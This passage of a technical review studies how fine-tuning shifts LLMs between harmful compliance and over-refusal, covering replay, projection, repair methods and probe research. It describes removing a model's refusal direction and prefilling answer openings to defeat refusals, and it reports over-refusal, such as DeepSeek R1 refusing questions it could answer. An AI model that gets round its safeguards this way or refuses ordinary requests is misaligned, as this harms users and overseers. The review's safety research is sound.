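To prevent the shift, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed the same 500 safety examples into the data for every task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. They drew the examples from WildJailbreak, a safety training dataset, keeping only harmful requests that the original model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered.

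They then trained on

total loss = task loss + β × answer loss + α × matching loss

The answer loss is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the supplied answers. The matching loss, used in a kind of training called distillation, averages the squared differences between the model's logits and the original model's. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities.

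Suppose that at the start of an answer to a risky request, the original model gives a logit of 2 to a token that begins a refusal and 1 to a token that begins a helpful answer. Ignoring all other tokens, it refuses 73% of the time. If the supplied answer is a refusal, the answer loss keeps falling as the refusal rate rises towards 100%. The matching loss is zero when the logits are 2 and 1, and it grows if either logit changes.

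When training starts, the model is identical to the original, so the matching loss is zero and can only resist later changes. The answer loss starts above zero and immediately pushes the model towards the supplied answers.

Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four methods. The table shows the average results over three orders.

| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
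|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks + supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks + matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks + both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

### A new balance or the old one

After training on supplied answers, Mistral went from carrying out half of the harmful requests to almost none, but it also refused two thirds of the hard harmless prompts. The same kind of training raised Llama's over-refusal on XSTest from 4.8% to 24.9%. The hard OR-Bench prompts left less room for an increase because the original Llama already refused most of them.

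Matching kept both models close to their old balance, including its faults. Mistral still carried out nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hard harmless prompts. These faults did not come from the replayed examples, because the researchers had removed every request that the original model handled badly. Matching the original model's responses to requests it handled well also kept the fine-tuned model close to it on other requests. Training on supplied refusals made the model more likely to refuse requests well beyond the 350 it had trained on.

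Matching therefore suits a developer who is happy with the existing balance, but not one who starts with a model like Mistral.

On Llama, using both losses kept harmful compliance about as low as using supplied answers alone, with less over-refusal on XSTest (10.5% instead of 24.9%). But this version was not safer than the original on every test, since over all six orders it complied with 4.7% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, compared with 4.1% for the original.

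Scores on the three tasks did not reflect the change in over-refusal. Mistral's final score for code was between 53.2 and 54.1 whichever method the researchers used, up from 9.8 before training. An organisation that tested only its own tasks and a set of harmful requests would think that supplied answers had worked perfectly.

Gemma-2-9B, tested with one order, showed the same pattern. Supplied answers lowered harmful compliance from the original 2.1% to 1.2% but raised over-refusal from 79.0% to 91.6%. There was little harmful compliance to remove, so the method mostly added refusals of harmless requests.

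### Changing the mix

The proportions of the replayed examples also affect the balance, as they did in Bai and colleagues' early RLHF work. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated two of the Mistral orders using both losses and equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. In one order, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0% and harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0% and harmful compliance rose from 6.7% to 7.9%.

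These runs bring the number of Mistral versions to six. Ranked from highest harmful compliance to lowest, they are the model trained on tasks only, the original, matching, both losses with the equal mix, both losses with the main mix, and supplied answers alone. Over-refusal rises at every step. None of the remedies improved on the original in both respects, so on this evidence a gain on one objective still came with a loss on the other after the later stages. Better replay data might still improve the results, since every version used 500 examples from the same source.

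As an alternative, *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a form of distillation in which the model produces its own training targets, guided by a safety policy. In tests on three models, the method reduced harmful compliance on AdvBench requests to zero and caused less over-refusal on XSTest than existing training methods did. The tests covered only initial safety training, so they don't show whether the balance survives training on later tasks. The results suggest that some of the over-refusal comes from training on answers unlike the model's own, which Fraser and colleagues had found to be the main source of damage in benign fine-tuning.

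### The refusal direction is a poor guide

A developer might hope to protect harmlessness by preserving the part of the model that produces refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this using activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. They averaged the activations at one layer over 112 harmful prompts and subtracted the average over 112 harmless ones. Researchers call the resulting direction in the space of activations the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that removing it nearly eliminates refusals of harmful prompts in 13 open models.

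The change in Mistral's refusal direction was a poor predictor of the model's behavior. Matching kept the direction almost unchanged (cosine similarity to the original of 0.976), but harmful compliance was 46.7%. Using both losses gave a similarity of 0.960 and harmful compliance of 7.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning and supplied answers rotated the direction by similar amounts (cosine similarities of 0.737 and 0.718), but one made Mistral much more compliant with harmful requests and the other made it refuse nearly all of them.

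Training on supplied answers also seems to have changed how Llama refuses. Removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of the original model's refusals and 71% of the model's refusals after matching, but only 6% after training on supplied answers. Refusals in the model trained on supplied answers must depend largely on something else, perhaps a different direction or the same kind of direction at another layer. The researchers could not tell which because they tested only one layer per model on 60 prompts.

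### Earlier attempts at replay

Researchers have used safety examples to offset training for helpfulness since at least 2023, when Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues published *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals. Because these were base models, the aim was to create a balance during instruction training, not to preserve an existing one. Using just 3% safety examples made the models substantially safer with little loss on standard benchmarks, but using too many made them refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used about 9% replay examples in their experiments. They did not test a smaller share, which might have caused less over-refusal.

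In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of methods. They gave Llama 2 7B safety training on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, then fine-tuned it on a single later task, either mathematics, film reviews or code. After ordinary mathematics training, harmful compliance was 66.0%. Matching the earlier model's logits on replayed harmful prompts kept harmful compliance to 0.5% but lowered mathematics accuracy from 24.8% to 22.0%.

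They measured over-refusal only in a harsher setting, where 10% of the new training data was harmful. The table gives averages over three tests of each kind.

| Method | Mathematics, harmful compliance | Mathematics, over-refusal | Code, harmful compliance | Code, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 1.3% | 86.9% | 0.9% |
| Matching logits on replayed harmful prompts | 2.3% | 14.4% | 1.7% | 16.1% |
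| Lisa (alternates between safety and task training) | 1.8% | 18.0% | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| Matching internal states on the task data | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

The comparison lacks the over-refusal rate from before fine-tuning, so we cannot tell whether 14.4% was the original rate or whether the remedy added refusals. The replayed examples were all refusals of harmful prompts, which could have made the model more cautious.

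The last method uses no safety examples. It keeps the model's final internal state on each task example close to what it was before fine-tuning, and it gave by far the best combination of the two rates. But it failed when the harmful share of the data rose to 20%, and harmful compliance jumped to 55.6%. On Mistral-7B, it also cut mathematics accuracy to 36.6%, against 49.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. There is also some reason to doubt the figures, because the paper's main results give this method exactly the same harmful compliance with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

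### Keeping updates away from harmlessness

Projection methods restrict the directions in which the weights can move. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *SafeAnchor*, combined this with replay while training Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn. They used 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that most affect safe behaviour, then removed most of each update in those directions. They also penalised changes to the model's outputs on the safety examples. After each subject, they tested the model and briefly replayed the examples if its safety had fallen by more than 5%.

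The safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 85.2 with SafeAnchor. Performance on the three subjects was almost the same (62.7 and 61.4). Projection alone accounted for most of the difference in safety, with a safety score of 82.4. Mixing 10% safety data into each subject's training, a simple form of replay, gave 64.8.

These scores are only indirect evidence about harmlessness in the sense used here, because they average refusals of harmful requests with truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The average fell by 47.8 points, a total of 143 points across the three parts, so even a complete loss of refusals could not explain the whole fall. Guo and colleagues also do not report an over-refusal rate. Their penalty on changed outputs resembles matching, which suggests that the method would preserve the old balance, but they did not test this.

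SafeAnchor slowed the drift but did not stop it. When the researchers added finance and science, the score fell by about 2 points per subject, reaching 81.6 after five subjects. This may be because the output penalty measures distance from the model as it was after the previous subject, so small changes can accumulate, as they do in the KL theory.

The order of subjects mattered little here. Ordinary fine-tuning ended with an average score between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. This average may understate the effect, though, because a 13-point difference in refusals would move it by only about 4 points.

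A simpler kind of projection needs no safety examples. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its assistant version and treated the difference as the direction of alignment. After fine-tuning, they compared the adapter's change in each layer with this direction. Where the two differed too much, they replaced the change with its projection onto the alignment direction.

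They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning it on Alpaca's ordinary instructions. The share of harmful requests that the model answered without a refusal phrase fell from 86.67% to 6.67%, and the quality of its ordinary answers improved slightly. They did not measure over-refusal, which is a risk because the difference between a base model and an assistant contains everything the assistant learned, including any excessive caution.

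Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found this trade-off on Llama-3-8B, where Safe LoRA lowered harmful compliance from 38.3% to 20.3% but raised over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%. Plotted on these two measures, the result lies almost on a straight line between the fine-tuned model and the original, as one might expect if projection had undone part of the fine-tuning. Simply training on code last worked better, giving 19.6% harmful compliance with over-refusal still near 11%.

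On Mistral, the same setting did not help, and harmful compliance was 72.4%. In one order, the strictest setting reduced harmful compliance from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original 52.1%. But this setting projects every change to the weights, and the researchers did not check whether the model could still do its new tasks.

### Repairs after training

Refusals can be easy to restore after fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, 50 safety examples were enough to repair a model after benign fine-tuning on 5,000 samples, and its general ability was largely unaffected. Starting every answer with "I'm sorry", without any training, cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. These results don't show that the old balance between helpfulness and harmlessness returns. An apology at the start of every answer would probably make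 the model refuse many harmless requests too.

Two papers from November 2026 propose repairs that change the weights directly. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes a way to write the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, developed a similar patch and also measured over-refusal. For each table of weights W that they patch, the change is

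ΔW = λ × v × (vᵀW)

where v is a safety direction taken from the original assistant and λ sets the strength. The patch strengthens whatever the layer already writes along v. At the λ of 0.2 used for small models, it makes that part of the output 20% larger, whether the request is harmful or not.

Han and Takahashi compared their patch with two earlier repairs on eight public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B. SafetyLock adds a safety direction to the activations while the model runs. RESTA adds the difference in weights between the original assistant and a deliberately unaligned copy. The rates below are averages over several tests, converted from the paper's scores.

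| Version | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 44.2% | 72.6% |
| Derived models, no repair | 49.1% | 70.0% |
| With SafetyLock | 43.4% | 83.8% |
| With RESTA | 43.3% | 68.4% |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 40.7% | 72.1% |

SafetyLock mostly added refusals, and it also reduced knowledge and reasoning scores from 7.3 to 1.1 out of 100. The new patch returned over-refusal almost exactly to the original model's level, with harmful compliance somewhat lower than the original's. RESTA had slightly lower rates of both over-refusal and harmful compliance than the unrepaired models, which is consistent with an actual improvement in the trade-off.

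The differences are small, however, and the measurements are noisy. Three judge models labelled each answer, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. Relying on a single judge could turn an apparent gain in harmlessness into a loss. The eight models tested also included the base model and one deliberately altered to remove its refusals, so the averages don't describe benign fine-tuning alone.

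The trade-off was clearer in larger models. On four models derived from Qwen3.5-27B, the patch lowered harmful compliance by 5.6 points and raised over-refusal by 7.6 points.

Some of that rise in over-refusal may come from how the researchers chose the safety direction. They computed it by subtracting average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, and many of the harmless prompts came from over-refusal tests. When they used ordinary Alpaca instructions instead, the patch lowered over-refusal in one Llama model by 1.2 points rather than raising it by 4.8, and it reduced harmful compliance slightly more. In a Qwen model trained on harmful data, the patch lowered over-refusal by 4.5 points rather than raising it by 4.2, but it reduced harmful compliance by only 1.6 points, compared with 4.6 before.

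## Measurements inside models before and after fine-tuning

When fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but refuse less often. In both cases it complies with more harmful requests, but it has to relearn the distinction only in the first. For benign fine-tuning, measurements of activations inside open models mostly support the second explanation.

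### Freezing a probe

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of activations for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that works on one such list. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Researchers choose the weights and the constant b so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones score low. The probe only adds b to a weighted sum of the activations, so if it separates the two kinds of request, the activations must already contain the distinction in a simple form.

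A frozen probe keeps the weights it had for the original model, so it tests whether the distinction is still there in the same form after fine-tuning. A new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model would only show that the information is still somewhere in the activations, perhaps rearranged so that the rest of the network no longer responds to it.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues used frozen probes in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request, where the model has processed the whole request, and at the last token before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token. The second position is part of the fixed template that starts the assistant's turn.

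They fitted the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on 288 others of each kind. One measure was AUROC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Because AUROC started close to 1, they also measured how far apart the two groups were:

separation = (average harmful score − average harmless score) / spread of scores within the groups

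Retention is the separation after fine-tuning divided by the separation before it. If the groups start 8 spreads apart and end 4 apart, retention is 0.5, but with bell-shaped scores AUROC would still be about 0.998, so the ranking would remain almost perfect.

### Results from 138 fine-tuned models

Cao and colleagues studied eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each one with LoRA on five benign datasets, using 1,600 examples per run and three random seeds. They also trained all the weights of two models on three of the datasets, for a total of 138 fine-tuned versions. They counted refusal as weakened if harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points, which happened in 84 versions.

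How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. In the seven models of the main experiment, the instruction dataset Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18, and Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. GSM8K's mathematics problems weakened it in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, and MedQA's medical exam questions never did. Training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did, leaving harmful compliance between 41% and 84%. Mathematics data was less safe for the small Qwen model studied by Springer and colleagues.

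The frozen probe worked as well as before at the request's last token. Its AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. This held even for a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

At the last token before the answer, however, median retention was 0.38 where refusal had weakened and 0.87 where it had held. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. With the original cut-off score, the probe now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this token, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token.

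One test request asks for instructions on how to rob a bank. Requests are scored on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. In the original Llama-3.1-8B, this request scored 1.02 just before the model answered, and the model refused. After training on Alpaca, the score was 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After training on GSM8K, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

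The score for a question about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30 after the same Alpaca training, yet the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal. But scores typically fell further for requests the models complied with (to a median of 0.39) than for those they refused (0.62). The scores before fine-tuning barely predicted which requests the models would comply with afterward, so fine-tuning had not simply made them comply with requests that had been borderline.

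The more harmful compliance rose, the less separation remained before the answer, with a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 138 versions. At the request's last token, the two were almost unrelated (0.16). The measure can rank versions of one model, but it's a poor way to compare different models. Retained separation was 0.57 to 0.76 in versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal, but 0.42 to 0.50 in five versions of Gemma whose harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points.

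The internal change also came early. In the LoRA runs that researchers tracked step by step and that ended with weakened refusal, median retention was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final 0.45. Harmful compliance had risen by 9 points by then, compared with 22 at the end. This order would be expected if the internal change helped cause the weaker refusals, but it doesn't prove that it did.

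### What the probe picks up

The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Dolly and Alpaca, so a probe might partly detect the style of each dataset. Cao and colleagues checked for this and several other problems. The table gives median retention in each test.

| Test | Request's last token, refusal weakened | Request's last token, refusal held | Before the answer, refusal weakened | Before the answer, refusal held |
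|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| New probe for each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Safe and unsafe XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The most important test used requests from sources other than those used to fit the probe. The probe was weaker on these requests even before fine-tuning, with an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.96 when the harmless requests were ordinary ones. Fine-tuning that weakened refusal then removed about a sixth of the separation between harmful and harmless requests at the request's last token. So the distinction survives almost completely on requests like those used to fit the probe, and mostly on others.

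At the token before the answer, a newly trained probe recovered part of what the frozen probe had lost, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information there. The length probe shows that the representation at this token changes regardless of the property measured, as expected, since every training example teaches the model how to begin an answer. Some of the fall to 0.38 is therefore not specific to harmfulness, but the difference between cases where refusal weakened and cases where it held is much larger for harmfulness than for length.

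A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, the activations also carry the length of a request, which need not affect whether the model refuses. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either token and leave open whether the surviving distinction could help restore refusals. If it could, a developer might repair harmlessness without adding many refusals of harmless requests.

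The two probes differ sharply on harmless requests that look risky. In the original models, the probe before the answer flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests from other sources, but also 47% to 83% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. The probe at the request's last token flagged 27% to 51% and 1% to 6%, respectively. The reading before the answer therefore looks more like an inclination to refuse, justified or not. Since benign fine-tuning lowers that reading, over-refusal should fall too, as it did when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Llama and Mistral. But Cao and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates, and no probe of harmfulness measures the quality of a model's help when it does comply.

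### One refusal direction or several

In earlier work, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) changed whether chat models refused by editing their activations directly. They studied models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and computed a refusal direction for each, defined as the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They computed a candidate direction at every layer and every template token after the instruction, then kept the one that worked best on separate prompts.

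To remove a direction from an activation list x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

new x = x − (x · r) × r

where r is the direction scaled to length 1. If x is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Applied at every layer and token, this made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused. Adding the direction at one layer had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous.

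These edits change behaviour, so they provide causal evidence, which a probe can't. The direction also connects the experiment to benign fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues computed it at the last token before the answer and found that separation along it fell to a median of 0.43 where refusal had weakened, compared with 0.88 where refusal had held.

Researchers dispute whether refusal has a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions so that adding one would make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it would make the model answer harmful ones without changing its other answers. They found cones of directions that worked, each made up of positive combinations of several perpendicular directions. They also found directions where intervening on one left the others unaffected, which suggests that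 refusal has more than one mechanism.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any one of them raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction instead changed how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing information.

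Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals and brought over-refusal close to zero, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. So one direction can be enough to control refusals of dangerous requests even if other directions are also involved in refusal.

The two later studies disagree more seriously about the trade-off. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, at any given level of over-refusal on XSTest, their trained directions refused more harmful requests than directions computed by subtracting averages. Joad and colleagues found almost no difference between directions, but they computed all of theirs by subtraction, so directions trained to leave harmless requests alone could well do better. Han and Takahashi's repair supports this possibility, since its effect on over-refusal depended on which harmless prompts they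 used to compute the direction.

Given this dispute, it is less surprising that drift in one refusal direction predicted behaviour so poorly in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay experiments. A model can keep that direction but respond to it more or less strongly, or it can come to rely on a different direction.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Weaker refusal does not necessarily mean a weaker grasp of what is harmful, because models appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. The activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the request's last token, but resembled those for other accepted requests at the last token before the answer. In Llama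 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test to distinguish them. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request such as baking a cake, the model's output was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the output to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it unchanged.

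The result for the refusal direction is ambiguous. A commenter on the researchers' online summary pointed out that "No" is an answer to the question, not a refusal to answer it. The researchers replied that the direction may work by producing words of refusal, in which case it would favour "No" regardless of how the model represented the request. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing because that direction usually produces refusals but here produced an affirmative word.

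Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness signal survived when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful instructions. The later frozen-probe study extends this finding to fine-tuning on benign data and to far more models. *HARC* (2026) builds on the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions with a training method that couples them, so that a signal of harm is more likely to come with refusal.

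In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) compared 18 base models with their assistant versions and traced harmfulness detection and the push towards refusal to different training stages. Probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and post-training did not systematically improve this. Post-training did strengthen the push towards refusal. The researchers measured that push by how much each part of the network raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words, and how much larger this effect was for harmful requests.

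Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The push from the MLPs grew in all 18 pairs. The median share of the positive push that came from the final quarter of the layers rose from 23% before post-training to 64% after. In six models that reason before answering, the push stayed weak throughout the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the answer.

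On this account, pretraining supplies most of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and post-training connects that ability to refusal. A later stage that disrupted mainly this connection would produce the pattern that Cao and colleagues found. The evidence for this account depends partly on a fixed list of refusal and compliance words, which could miss refusals with unusual openings.

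### Where the connection weakens

*When Safety Routing Breaks* attributes the loss of safety after fine-tuning to the last layers. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, which reduced its compliance with harmful requests to zero. They then trained all its weights on 100 Alpaca examples, and compliance rose to 59.6%. When they converted the activations of intermediate layers into word scores, the scores of refusal words still rose through the network, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher.

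They then copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's activations restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliance words in the safe model. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the change.

That conclusion is too strong, because activations copied after the final layer contain nearly everything the safe model has computed, wherever in the network the two models began to differ. The only step left is to convert them into word scores. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, versions whose refusal had weakened diverged from versions whose refusal had held between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, and the difference was visible by the halfway point in five of the eight models. So the change is present in the last layers but probably starts earlier.

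The ease of repair is better evidence that the distinction survives. After the 100-example training, ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero. The 100-example training also lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.1% to 47.2%. With LoRA, accuracy was 65.3% and harmful compliance rose only to 11.0%.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for fragile refusals in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot".

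The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. If training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.9 to 0.001, harmful answers become very rare even if the probability of the rest stays at 0.9. But a model given the opening would still usually complete the answer. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time.

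They then tested whether protecting the opening would protect refusals during later training. Their method multiplies the usual training push on each token by

w = 2 / (1 + (new probability / old probability)^β)

At the start the two probabilities are equal and w is 1. Once training has doubled a token's probability, w is 0.4 if β is 2 but still 0.97 if β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the opening of an answer could not easily move far from what the old model would have written. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started with 1.5% harmful compliance, the results were:

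| Fine-tuning data | Harmful compliance, ordinary training | Harmful compliance, protected opening | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The method preserved most refusals even though it restricted only the openings of harmless answers. This fits the frozen-probe results, because the last token before the answer is where the model generates its first word. Gemma adds little evidence, because its harmful compliance never exceeded 3% with or without the protection. Like matching the old model's outputs, protecting the opening would presumably preserve existing over-refusal.

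Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute the shallowness of safety training to a training signal that weakens at later positions in the answer. The depth also depends partly on the training method. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

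A model's activations can still distinguish harmful from harmless content late in an answer, even if its refusals are shallow. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the template tokens that introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of answers. Activations at these tokens separated harmful from harmless content far better than activations at the answer's own tokens, and the separation improved the later the tokens were inserted.

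## Records of released models across stages and updates

Most of the experiments so far used small models or short training runs. Developers of released models run the full training pipeline, and some publish a safety score for each stage. Few publish an over-refusal rate alongside it, so their figures are better evidence of whether harmlessness changed than of how the change affected helpfulness.

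### Two early pipelines

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 describes five rounds of RLHF, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In the reinforcement learning at the end, Meta rewarded each answer by its safety score if the prompt was risky or that score was below 0.15, and by its helpfulness score otherwise.

Rewarding both objectives did not prevent forgetting. Meta trained the third-round model only on answers from the second round, and the model became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier rounds, a form of replay.

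According to DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, the reasoning model scored 63.7% on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributed the gap mainly to R1 refusing some questions after safety training, and wrote that R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. The safety training, which came in the last stage, apparently made R1 refuse questions it could answer.

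### Olmo 3 stage by stage

The Olmo 3 models can be examined more closely because their developers released the weights after each training stage. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before answering, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on SORRY-Bench and on 1,200 harmful requests from another test, AILuminate. A Claude model judged the final answers. The last column gives the safety score that *Olmo 3* reports, where higher is safer.

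| Version | Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | Harmful compliance, AILuminate | Developers' safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | – |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% | 65.8 |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% | 67.7 |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% | 70.7 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 89.5 |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% | 89.9 |
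| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 87.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the harmlessness. Safety datasets supplied about 4% of the prompts at this stage for Think and 5% for Instruct. The Instruct model started from the Think model's supervised fine-tuned weights, so its 3.0% rate on SORRY-Bench is a further drop from the Think model's 8.9%.

DPO then raised harmful compliance in both models on both tests, by 2.3 to 4.4 percentage points. When Latif and colleagues ran one model twice with the same settings, its rates differed by less than a point. Harmful compliance also rose under SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is stricter, from 14.2% to 24.9% for Instruct and from 34.9% to 46.3% for Think.

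A rise at this stage is surprising, since many developers use preference training to make models safer, and about 6% of Think's DPO prompts and 10% of Instruct's came from safety datasets. The way the developers built the preference pairs may explain the rise. For Think, they took the preferred answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. They wanted a clear contrast in ability, which teaches reasoning well, but for a harmful request this method labels the larger model's answer as preferred whether or not it is safer. Many of Instruct's pairs were built the same way, and a GPT judge chose others.

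Whether measured safety rises or falls after DPO can depend on the test. The developers' own safety score did not fall in either 7-billion-weight model, but it fell from 92.1 to 88.9 in the 32-billion-weight Instruct model.

### Was there a price in helpfulness?

*Olmo 3* also reports length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests. DPO nearly doubled the smaller Instruct model's score, from 21.8 to 43.3. This gain in helpfulness is large compared with the rise of 2 to 4 points in harmful compliance, but there is no evidence that the gain required the rise.

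If helpfulness and harmlessness traded off strongly, the AlpacaEval and safety scores should usually have moved in opposite directions from one version to the next. They did so in only four of the nine steps for which the developers report both scores. In three of those four, safety rose and AlpacaEval fell. But AlpacaEval contains ordinary requests, so a model could start refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous without losing many points.

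The developers also measured how safety examples affected general ability in small trial runs of supervised fine-tuning. In trials for a model that answers directly, adding safety examples lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0, a larger drop than any other kind of data caused, and lowered a programming score from 23.2 to 14.0. Every other kind of data also lowered at least one score. Adding code examples, for instance, lowered the score for following precise instructions from 61.7 to 57.3. In trials for the reasoning model, adding safety examples raised the average over nine benchmarks from 39.2 to 40.9, although programming again got worse.

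### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

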